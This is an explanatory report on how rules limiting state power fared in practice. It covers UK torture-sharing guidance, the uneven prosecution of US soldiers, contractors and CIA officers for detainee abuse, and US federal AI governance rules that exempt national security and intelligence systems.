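Nearly all of this happened before Britain had public rules on the subject. The government published its first Consolidated Guidance in July 2010 and replaced it with *The Principles* from January 2020. These cover the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and now also the National Crime Agency and counter-terrorism police. An officer who knows or believes that a detainee will be tortured must not send questions or share intelligence. If there is a real risk of torture, the presumption is against doing either, and the officer must refer the case to ministers.

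A presumption is weaker than a ban because it allows exceptions. A Ministry of Defence policy that became public in 2019 had let ministers approve sharing intelligence despite a serious risk of torture if they thought the benefits justified it. Publication has also helped to tighten the rules, because people can't challenge an instruction in court if they have never seen it. The 2010 guidance allowed hooding in some circumstances. The Equality and Human Rights Commission challenged it, and in 2011 the High Court ruled that it had to change.

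### Why some limits held

A separate regime can restrain a security service. FISA did so for more than twenty years, with a secret court and looser evidence requirements than the police face. Israel's 1999 judgment probably reduced abuse too, although it did so by removing the service's special rules. The British regime before 2010 did not stop officers from working with partners who abused prisoners. Neither the CIA's separate rules nor its lawyers stopped it from keeping Muhammad Rahim awake for 138 hours in 2007.

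FISA hearings are as secret as the CIA programme was, so secrecy does not explain the difference. The FISA court belonged to another branch of government and had to approve each wiretap before or soon after it began. The CIA's director approved his own agency's interrogation plans, and in Israel senior officers of the service advised on their own subordinates' use of force. A British minister is outside the agency but also responsible for its success.

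Precise wording helped when the outside check failed. The government relied on Yoo's opinion to bypass the court for years, but once more officials saw the opinion, they could compare it with a statute that used the word "exclusive" and gave the President fifteen days in wartime. Steven Bradbury's 2007 opinion for the CIA interpreted a test of whether conduct "shocks the conscience", and an official who disagreed with him would have had no comparably precise wording to cite.

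Open-ended emergency powers have the worst record. FISA lets officials act first in an emergency, but they must soon inform a judge. Israel's necessity defence has no such deadline, and because prosecutors have charged no interrogators, no trial court has had to decide whether a claimed emergency was real.

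## Who was held to account when interrogation limits were broken?

American courts convicted dozens of soldiers and one CIA contractor, but no CIA officers, of abusing prisoners in the years after September 11. Most of the known abuse happened before the Detainee Treatment Act, so the Act's exemption for the CIA can't be the main reason no officers were convicted.

### Courts-martial

In the spring of 2006, Human Rights Watch published a count of how often the military had prosecuted its own people, based on cases that researchers could document. Cully Stimson of the Pentagon gave the UN Committee against Torture another count that spring, which Crawley (2006) reported for the State Department's news service in *U.S. Prohibits All Torture; 103 Troops Court-Martialed for Abuse*.

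| | Human Rights Watch, to 10 April 2006 | Pentagon, May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts-martial | 64 | 103 |
| Convictions | 54 | 89 |
| Sentences of a year or more | 10 | 19 |

The Pentagon's count is probably more complete, because the Pentagon would not give the researchers details of individual cases. The conviction rates are close, at 84 and 86 percent. But the researchers had linked about 600 US personnel to abuse, so most of those implicated were never tried.

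Military prosecutors could win convictions without proving torture because military law has broader offences, such as dereliction of duty and "cruelty and maltreatment". That law does not ordinarily cover CIA officers. A court-martial convicted a Marine of cruelty and maltreatment for making four Iraqi juveniles kneel beside a ditch and firing his weapon to simulate an execution. His sentence was thirty days of hard labour without confinement and a fine of $1,056. Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, whose abuse of prisoners appeared in the Abu Ghraib photographs, were sentenced to ten and eight years.

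Commanders decide whether a case goes to trial. In more than seventy cases, they had evidence to support a prosecution but chose a reprimand, extra duty or another lesser measure. More than ten of the people disciplined this way were implicated in homicides.

Officers rarely faced trial. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. Human Rights Watch found no officer who had been charged on that basis. Five officers faced other charges, and the three who were convicted had taken part in abuse or ordered it. When the UN committee asked whether supervisors had been held accountable, Stimson answered "emphatically yes", which is defensible only if reprimands and similar measures count as accountability. In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that Defense Secretary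 Donald Rumsfeld's approval of harsh methods was a direct cause of abuse at Guantanamo, but he faced no charges.

Soldiers also seem to have been less likely to be held to account when their superiors regarded their treatment of detainees as a proper part of interrogation. In January 2004, troops of the 82nd Airborne Division held four Iraqis who worked for Reuters and NBC. The men later said that soldiers had beaten and humiliated them. In a summary, the Army acknowledged that soldiers had deliberately put the men "under stress, to include sleep deprivation, in order to facilitate interrogation", but concluded that this was not torture. The investigators never interviewed the four men, and the Army refused to reopen the case.

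### The conviction of David Passaro

Abdul Wali, an Afghan suspected of firing rockets at an American base, gave himself up at the gate of Asadabad Firebase on 18 June 2003. David Passaro, a CIA contractor and former Special Forces soldier, beat him with a flashlight and kicked him during questioning. Wali died in custody. A jury in North Carolina convicted Passaro of felony assault and three misdemeanours in August 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Contractor Guilty in Beating of Detainee* reported that prosecutors had chosen not to charge Passaro with murder. Strong local objections had prevented an autopsy, so the cause of death would have been hard to prove.

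Prosecutors relied on a provision of the Patriot Act that let federal courts try American civilians for crimes on US installations abroad. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2009 but wanted a fuller explanation of the sentence. The judge then reduced the sentence from 100 months to 80, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Contract Employee Re-Sentenced for Assault Charge* (2010).

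The CIA did not protect Passaro, and its inspector general helped the FBI investigate him. He had also assaulted Wali on a base full of soldiers who could be witnesses, and the Office of Legal Counsel had never approved beating anyone with a flashlight. By April 2006 the Pentagon and the CIA's inspector general had referred twenty cases to the Justice Department, and only Passaro's had led to an indictment.

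### Torture and war crimes charges

Prosecutors charged Passaro with assault, although Congress had made torture abroad a federal crime in 1994. To convict him of torture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Prosecution of Overseas Torture* (2025), they would have had to prove that he acted under colour of law, meaning with real or claimed official authority, against someone in his custody or physical control. They would also have had to prove that he specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The maximum sentence for torture is twenty years, or death if the victim dies.

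By 2025, juries had convicted at least three people under this statute, none of them for interrogating prisoners on behalf of the United States.

- Charles "Chuckie" Taylor Jr., an American, had tortured suspected opponents of his father, the president of Liberia.
- Ross Roggio, also an American, had tortured an employee in Iraq while running an illegal weapons project.
- Michael Sang Correa had tortured people in The Gambia after a failed coup. He was the first foreigner convicted under the statute, and a judge sentenced him to 810 months.

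According to Human Rights First's *First Ever Conviction Under 1994 Torture Statute*, Taylor's lawyers argued that causing severe pain had not been his "precise objective", a test they took from a 2002 Justice Department memorandum. The jury convicted him anyway. A CIA officer would have had a stronger version of this argument, because the Justice Department had advised his agency on the methods he was using.

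The War Crimes Act has been used even less. Congress passed it in 1996, and the Justice Department brought the first charges under it in December 2023, against four Russia-affiliated soldiers accused of torturing an American in Ukraine. Congress made the 2006 amendments to the act retroactive to 1997, so prosecutors could no longer use it against someone who had humiliated a prisoner at Abu Ghraib or a CIA site without committing one of the crimes on the new list.

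### The Durham inquiry

John Durham, a federal prosecutor from Connecticut, came closest to charging CIA officers. In January 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey asked him to investigate the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. According to Truthout, the CIA destroyed 92 tapes, some of which showed prisoners being waterboarded. Durham closed that part of his work in late 2010 without bringing charges.

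Mukasey's successor, Eric Holder, had by then widened the inquiry to the treatment of prisoners. Durham examined possible CIA involvement with 101 detainees, some of whom had never been in the agency's custody. In 2011 he recommended full criminal investigations of two deaths and no further action on the other cases.

One of the dead was Gul Rahman, the prisoner chained to a concrete floor at COBALT in November 2002. Human Rights Watch, which dated his death to December, reported that the CIA had promoted the officer implicated in it. The other was Manadel al-Jamadi, who died at Abu Ghraib in November 2003 while a CIA interrogator was questioning him.

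Holder closed both investigations in August 2012. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation*, he said that the admissible evidence would not be enough to "obtain and sustain a conviction" and that the inquiry did not settle whether the conduct was proper. According to Human Rights Watch and the ACLU (2016), the UN Committee against Torture expressed concern two years later that the United States was still failing to investigate such allegations fully.

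Al-Jamadi's death allows an unusually direct comparison between military and CIA accountability, because Navy personnel captured him before the CIA questioned him. Nine of them received non-judicial punishment. A tenth, Lieutenant Andrew Ledford, was tried for assault and dereliction of duty and was acquitted. No CIA officer stood trial. The military had an advantage here because it could punish people without the proof a criminal court would require.

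### How legal advice protected interrogators

When Holder widened Durham's inquiry in 2009, he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the Office of Legal Counsel's guidance. Durham therefore looked mainly for unauthorized methods. This limit was a prosecutor's decision, not a court ruling, but it meant that no jury would consider waterboarding that stayed within the 2002 opinion.

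If Holder had decided otherwise, the interrogators could have used the good-faith defence in section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act against some war-crimes charges. Courts had also recognized older defences, which Garcia divides into overlapping categories. "Entrapment by estoppel" applies when an official tells someone an act is legal and the person reasonably relies on that. The "public authority" defence applies when an official authorizes an act and has the actual power to do so. Some courts accept this defence even if the official only appeared to have that power.

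These defences have a fair purpose. It is unjust for a government to tell an officer that an act is lawful and later jail him for it, and few people would carry out difficult orders if they could not rely on legal advice. But the defences depend on the advice being honest and on someone being held to account if it was not. The Justice Department's ethics office concluded in 2009 that John Yoo and Jay Bybee, who wrote and signed the 2002 opinions, had committed professional misconduct. David Margolis, a senior department lawyer, overruled it the next year. He found that the two had shown poor judgment rather than misconduct, so the department did not refer them to the bar authorities, who could have disciplined them.

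Some CIA interrogators were not charged even though they used methods that nobody had approved, which neither legal advice nor Holder's promise covered. To prosecute them, Durham had to find witnesses and admissible evidence from secret prisons years after the event. He also had to consider time limits on prosecution and whether American courts had jurisdiction.

### The inspector general, Congress and the Red Cross

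The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, found some of the unapproved methods long before Durham did. His May 2004 report described officers threatening a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with a handgun and a power drill. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. The report led the CIA to suspend the techniques that summer, a more immediate effect than any criminal case had, but the inspector general could only recommend discipline. After Gul Rahman's death, a CIA board proposed suspending the officer in charge of the site for ten days without pay. According to the Senate committee's study, the agency's executive director overruled the board and took no action. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered a review of the inspector general's own office, which members of Congress saw as a threat to its independence.

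Congressional committees had less information because the CIA at first told only their leaders about the techniques. It did not brief the full committees until September 2006, on the day Bush made the programme public. The committees could not prosecute anyone, but the Senate study gave Congress the evidence for extending the manual to every agency in 2015. The CIA resisted the Senate study too. In 2014 its inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed files the Senate committee's staff were using. CIA director John Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, and a review board he appointed recommended no discipline.

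The Red Cross first met the fourteen prisoners after their transfer to Guantanamo. It usually keeps its prison reports confidential in exchange for access to prisoners, and it did so with its February 2007 report. Durham used the report as one of his sources. During the years when the CIA hid its prisoners, the Red Cross could not monitor their treatment, and it learned what had happened only after the worst treatment had ended.

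### The state secrets privilege

Former prisoners who sued for damages usually lost before any court heard evidence, because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after widows of civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and the judge must agree that there is a reasonable danger of exposing secrets. If both conditions are met, the government can withhold the evidence no matter how much the other side needs it, and the court decides whether the case can continue without it.

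Macedonian border guards detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, at the end of 2003, apparently because his name resembled that of an al-Qaeda suspect. The CIA flew him to Afghanistan, held him for about four months and left him on a road in Albania. He sued George Tenet, the CIA's former director, and several companies. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Virginia dismissed the suit because, it reasoned, he could not prove his claim, and the defendants could not answer it, without evidence about how the CIA organizes secret operations. Much of his story was already public, but the court held that those operational details were still secret.

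In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that they said had planned the flights that took them to be tortured. The Obama administration maintained the Bush administration's claim of state secrets privilege, and a federal appeals court in California dismissed the case in 2010 by 6 to 5. The majority thought that even if the men could rely on public evidence alone, the company could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of secrets. It suggested that the government or Congress might compensate the men instead.

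In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Abu Zubaydah sought evidence rather than damages. He wanted James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the psychologists who had designed the CIA's interrogation techniques, to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, but the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm it. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that confirmation by CIA contractors would amount to confirmation by the agency, and that foreign services might stop trusting it to keep their cooperation secret. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the government wanted to avoid embarrassment over facts that everyone knew. Justice Elena Kagan would have protected the location but let Abu Zubaydah seek evidence about his treatment, which meets Breyer's concern better than dismissing his request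 does.

### Suits against contractors

Former prisoners often sued contractors because the government was harder to sue. Federal law generally bars claims against the United States for injuries in a foreign country, and it substitutes the government as defendant when someone sues a federal employee over his work. Contractors don't automatically get that protection.

In *Salim v. Mitchell*, filed in 2015, two former prisoners and Gul Rahman's family sued the contract psychologists Mitchell and Jessen in Washington state. The government claimed privilege over some testimony but did not ask the judge to dismiss the whole case, probably because so much was already public in the Senate study. The parties settled in August 2017, weeks before trial, on confidential terms. The psychologists said the abuses had happened without their knowledge or consent. The CIA had agreed in 2007 to cover their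 company's legal liability, so the public may have paid part of the cost.

In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, filed in 2008, three Iraqis (a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist) sued CACI, the company that had supplied interrogators to the Army at Abu Ghraib. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate the law of nations. The first jury could not agree in April 2024, but a second jury that November found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

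CACI appealed, and in March 2026 the appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* reports that the majority rejected the argument that the abuse was too foreign for an American court, partly because the United States, not Iraq, had controlled the prison. In June, the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, an unrelated suit about aiding torture. It held that judges may not create new claims under the 1789 statute, leaving only those that correspond to three offences the statute's drafters knew: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

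The three men argued that their case resembled piracy because CACI had sought profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state. They added that the Fourth Circuit itself had compared the company to modern pirates. The court rejected the argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), reversing the judgment on 28 August 2026 and ordering the trial court to dismiss the case without prejudice. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, wrote separately that piracy means robbery at sea and that the plaintiffs' reading would allow any modern human-rights claim.

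The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict, their lawyers say in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). Their prospects look poor because the court decided *Cisco* only months earlier, and they need it to read that ruling's exception broadly. *Salim* also relied on the 1789 statute, so a similar suit would now face the same obstacle. A separate 1991 law allows torture victims to sue, but only if the torturer acted under a foreign government's authority.

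### European judgments

El-Masri won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after losing in Virginia. The court can't hear complaints against the United States, which never joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but it can judge the European states that helped the CIA.

| Prisoner | State | Judgment | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled El-Masri | Macedonia | December 2012 | €60,000 |
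| Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | Poland | July 2014 | €100,000 |
| Abu Zubaydah | Poland | July 2014 | €100,000 |
| Abu Omar and his wife | Italy | February 2016 | €85,000 |
| Abu Zubaydah | Lithuania | May 2018 | €100,000 |
| Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | Romania | May 2018 | €100,000 |
| Mustafa al-Hawsawi | Lithuania | January 2024 | €100,000 |

The court held these states responsible because their officials knew, or should have known, what the CIA was likely to do and had helped or allowed it. In El-Masri's case, it found that the CIA's treatment of him at Skopje airport was torture and that Macedonia was responsible for it. The court also handled secrecy very differently from the American courts. When Poland refused to hand over evidence, the judges drew inferences against it and built their account from flight records, expert testimony and published American documents, including the CIA inspector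 general's 2004 report.

When a state pays damages, the officials responsible may still go unpunished. Italian courts convicted 26 Americans, most of them CIA staff, of kidnapping the cleric Abu Omar in Milan in 2003. All were absent from their trials, and Italy imprisoned none of them. The convictions of Italian intelligence officials were overturned because the government invoked state secrecy, and the European Court of Human Rights criticized it for doing so. German prosecutors obtained arrest warrants for thirteen people over El-Masri's abduction, but the German government chose not to pursue their extradition from the United States.

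### Exemption, secrecy or legal advice?

| | Criminal cases in the United States | Civil cases in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 89 convictions by May 2006, mostly short sentences or none | Largely shielded by government immunity |
| Contractors | Passaro convicted of assault; no charges against CACI's interrogators | Settlement in *Salim*; CACI verdict overturned |
| CIA officers | No convictions | El-Masri's suit dismissed over state secrets |

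The comparison is rough because the groups did not commit the same acts in the same places, but it is still evidence that the exemption was not the main explanation. Before 2006 the law gave CIA officers no immunity from charges of assault or torture, and Passaro, who also worked for the CIA, went to prison.

Legal advice is the better-supported explanation for the lack of prosecutions over methods the Justice Department had approved, since Holder ruled out prosecuting anyone who followed that advice. The Army's treatment of the Reuters and NBC staff suggests that official acceptance protected soldiers in a similar way. Secrecy seems to have mattered more for unapproved abuse. The Abu Ghraib guards photographed their crimes and Passaro had soldiers around him, whereas the CIA destroyed its tapes and held prisoners where no outsider could see them. Soldiers were also subject to a disciplinary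 system in which charges were easier to prove.

The exemption mattered more in 2007, when the CIA kept Muhammad Rahim awake for days at a time. A military interrogator could hardly have argued that a lawyer's approval made it reasonable to ignore the Army's published list. But section 1004 gave the CIA's interrogators a strong defence as long as they stayed within the legal advice on their looser standard.

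## Which US rules on government AI stop at national security?

When a federal agency uses AI to decide who gets disaster aid or whom to investigate, it has to test the system, assess the risks and usually give people a way to challenge the result. These requirements don't apply if the AI is part of a national security system or the agency belongs to the Intelligence Community. Separate rules covered the excluded uses from October 2024 until President Donald Trump withdrew those rules in June 2026. By December 2026, his administration had not published a detailed replacement.

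### What ordinary agencies must do

The ordinary rules rest on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Most of the safeguards come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum only about a year old, and a later budget director could replace it just as quickly.

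The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. The AI still counts as high-impact if a person signs off on the decision. OMB presumes many uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing visa and asylum applicants, detecting benefit fraud and deciding whom to hire or fire.

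Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. It must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the AI.

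An agency can avoid some of these duties without invoking national security. An official can conclude in writing that a listed use is not high-impact, for example because the AI's output plays only a small part in the decision. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

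Agencies' public AI inventories give outsiders some way to check compliance. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. For each high-impact system in full use, an agency must report whether it has tested the system and whether people can appeal. It may withhold entries that disclosure law protects from release, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a legal violation. Even if it withholds an entry, it must publish how many requirements it has waived for that system.

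A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. In M-25-21, OMB recommended contract terms that protect government data, including a ban on using it to train a supplier's commercial products without the agency's express permission.

### Two exclusions that overlap

OMB memorandum M-25-21 does not cover AI "being used as a component of a National Security System", whichever agency runs it. Its duties for high-impact AI also "do not apply to elements of the Intelligence Community", though OMB encouraged those agencies to follow them.

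The Intelligence Community exemption, as written, is the narrower of the two. An intelligence agency with an ordinary, unclassified system still has to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a compliance plan and write a policy on generative AI. But it does not have to test a high-impact system or offer an appeal, even if the system only screens job applicants.

The inventory guidance has broader exemptions. It excludes AI in national security systems and any AI used "within the Intelligence Community", and it exempts the whole Department of Defense from keeping an inventory. The department must still report waivers and follow the high-impact rules for its ordinary systems.

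| Where the AI is used | High-impact duties | Inventory | Waiver reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Department outside the Intelligence Community, ordinary system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intelligence Community, ordinary system | No | No | No |
| Any agency, national security system | No | No | No |

In an example of the second row, if the Army uses an unclassified model to help decide promotions, it has to test the model and assess its effects on soldiers, but the model will not appear in a public inventory. Anyone who wants to know whether the Army did the testing and assessment has to learn about the model some other way.

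The purchasing rules in M-25-22 also exclude national security systems, as do those in M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum that requires AI suppliers to meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), M-26-04 encourages agencies to apply those standards to national security systems where practicable. The Pentagon told its buyers in October 2026 that compliance was mandatory, but it is unclear from the reports how its instructions treated such systems.

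### What counts as a national security system

Congress adopted the definition in 2002 as part of information-security law, long before these AI rules, and re-enacted it in 2014. A system qualifies if it meets any one of six tests in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) explains how agencies should apply these tests. NIST, the federal standards institute, developed the guideline with the Defense Department and the NSA, then published it.

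1. **The system involves intelligence activities.** Barker counts everything that intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on their work. The statute requires only that the system's function, operation or use "involves" such activities, so a system with a mixed purpose can qualify.
2. **It involves cryptologic activities related to national security.** This covers intercepting foreign signals as well as protecting the government's own secret communications.
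3. **It involves command and control of military forces.** A model that helps a commander direct troops would qualify.
4. **It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.** Barker limits this to weapons that the US military owns or controls and to weapons of mass destruction, so a police force's guns don't count.
5. **It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.** A system can pass this test years after an agency builds it, if a mission comes to depend on it.
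6. **Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.** This test turns on secrecy, whatever the system does.

Congress excluded routine administration, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the definition's fifth test but not from the others. Suppose the Army uses an AI model to schedule deliveries of spare parts. On an unclassified network, the model is not a national security system under the fifth test, however much a mission depends on the parts. If the Army runs the model on a network that is classified at all times, it is a national security system under the sixth test, even though it does the same work.

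The agency itself decides which systems qualify, through an information-security official appointed by its head. If the manager of a military or intelligence mission considers another agency's system critical, the manager must tell the agency that owns it. If the two disagree, either side can take the dispute to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body that sets security policy for these systems. Barker describes no way for a member of the public to challenge a designation.

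An agency that calls a system a national security system must also make it meet special security standards. Barker warned agencies against casually moving systems in and out of the category, since changing requirements are hard to satisfy. This burden should discourage an agency from using the label just to avoid an impact assessment, though less so if the system already runs on a classified network.

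Trump tightened the rules for tracking national security systems in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires every agency to keep an inventory of its systems and make it available to the director of the NSA. It also set up a working group to decide which civilian systems count as national security systems. These steps should help officials find some doubtful designations, but the inventories are for cybersecurity, and agencies do not have to publish them or list which systems use AI.

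NSPM-12 also has a wider definition, which adds Defense Department and intelligence systems holding information whose loss or disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on an agency's mission. That definition applies only to the cybersecurity memorandum, and M-25-21 still uses the six tests.

### One model in three offices

Agencies increasingly use general-purpose models, which makes it harder to exempt individual systems. In its October memorandum on AI and national security, the White House (2024) predicted that systems relying at least partly on shared AI might do work previously done by separate, purpose-built tools. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, distributes disaster aid, enforces immigration law and has its own intelligence office, so one model there could do several of these jobs.

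Imagine that the department buys a model that reads a person's records and estimates the chance that he is using a false identity.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses AI to check applications for disaster aid. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that AI for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, so FEMA must test the model, assess its effects and list it in the AI inventory. A flood victim whom the model wrongly flags should be able to have a person review the case.

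Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the same model to choose whom to investigate. Identifying suspects is also on OMB's list, and police work is not exempt. ICE therefore has the same duties, although it could argue that warning a suspect during an investigation would not be "appropriate". It may also be able to withhold details from the public inventory.

The department's intelligence office uses the model to look for foreign spies. The office belongs to the Intelligence Community, so it does not have to assess the model's impact, offer an appeal or report the use. Its system probably also meets the first of the six tests, which would exempt the model from M-25-21 altogether.

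Suppose the intelligence office runs the model and sends ICE a list of names. ICE could argue that it is not using AI, or that the AI is part of a national security system. A lawyer for someone on the list would point out that M-25-21 covers AI used on behalf of an agency, and that the model's output was the main basis for ICE's decision. M-25-21 does not specify which argument is correct. Even if the department centralized the model only to save money, people under investigation could lose the safeguards.

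For law-enforcement offices, waivers may matter more than exemptions. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reported that a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 still bans improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the directive doesn't require independent review of a waiver, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

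The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy. If the chief AI officer lifted the surveillance ban for a high-impact system, M-25-21 would still require testing and an impact assessment unless the officer waived those too and reported that waiver to OMB. But M-25-21 has no surveillance ban, so lifting the department's ban would not by itself require a report.

That same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency would check any AI the contractor used against the directive. FedScoop's report does not establish that the contractor uses AI for this work or that ICE has sought a waiver.

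### The 2024 rules for national security systems

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for the systems that the budget office's rules left out. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes a memorandum of 24 October 2024, later known as NSM-25, which covered AI used in national security systems or for military or intelligence purposes. Biden had ordered officials to prepare it a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110.

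The White House published a more detailed framework with it. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, an analysis by a privacy group, the framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Agencies also could not remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

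For more than a year, this separate regime was stricter than the ordinary one in one respect, because it gave intelligence agencies a list of banned uses. M-25-21 requires agencies such as those that administer benefits to manage the risks of high-impact AI and to stop using it if they cannot, but it does not ban any use outright. But the separate framework had the same weakness as Obama's 2009 interrogation order, because a later president could revoke it without Congress.

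Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left NSM-25 in place for another sixteen months. The memorandum seems to have lost influence sooner. When OMB excluded national security systems from M-25-21 in April 2025, it referred agencies to a Pentagon strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and a directive on autonomous weapons for guidance on those systems, but not to NSM-25.

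### What replaced them in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

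NSPM-11 bars the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others doing national-security work from using AI "to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". They must also follow the Constitution and privacy law when using AI, and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

Most of this repeats duties the agencies already had. A ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what other laws already forbid, so an agency has to ask its lawyers what those laws allow. The 2024 framework's ban on tracking people for exercising their rights gave analysts a more specific rule to check. The CIA faced a similar problem on interrogation in 2007, when it had to interpret a constitutional standard while the military had a list to follow.

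EPIC objected that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information about how to protect people's rights and contains nothing like the old framework. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for an arms-control journal, Klare (2026) instead saw NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security issued three days earlier as part of a shift towards caution. The text supports both readings, because it is much more specific about controlling AI systems than about protecting the people they affect. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to develop standard testing methods. An agency could meet those requirements and still use a reliable model to watch people it shouldn't.

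Under NSPM-11, agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system they depend on without government approval. Agencies must try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers. A supplier could still refuse to sell an AI system for a particular use, but it might lose government work.

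Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a full replacement for the framework, covering AI in national security systems. The new policy was to "maximize consistency" with rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Close consistency might require intelligence agencies to test high-impact systems much as benefits agencies do, but the qualifier leaves room for much less testing.

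The committee's membership gives some reason to expect a weaker policy. Under NSPM-12, its four members represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA and OMB, and a National Security Council staff member chairs it. All but the OMB member represent agencies whose own systems the policy would govern. Those agencies know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from loose rules.

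No such policy appeared to be public by December 2026. The administration may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it, and NSPM-11 also required a classified annex on the same timetable. The 2024 rules were gone, and only general principles were public in their place. Agencies could still have internal policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 required the department to update.

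### The law that remains

An intelligence agency exempt from M-25-21 still has to obey general law. The First Amendment protects people from punishment for their speech, and the Fourth protects them from unreasonable searches, whether an analyst or a model selects the target. FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, limits how agencies intercept communications. Executive Order 12333 requires them to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they collect, keep or share information about Americans.

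These laws mostly control what an agency may collect and what it may do to people. They do less to ensure that a model works. Suppose the NSA lawfully obtains a large set of messages and a model wrongly marks a man as a terrorist's courier. FISA restricts how the agency may obtain and use the messages, but it does not require the agency to measure how often the model makes this mistake. If an ordinary agency used the model to make decisions about him, M-25-21 would require testing, monitoring and perhaps an appeal.

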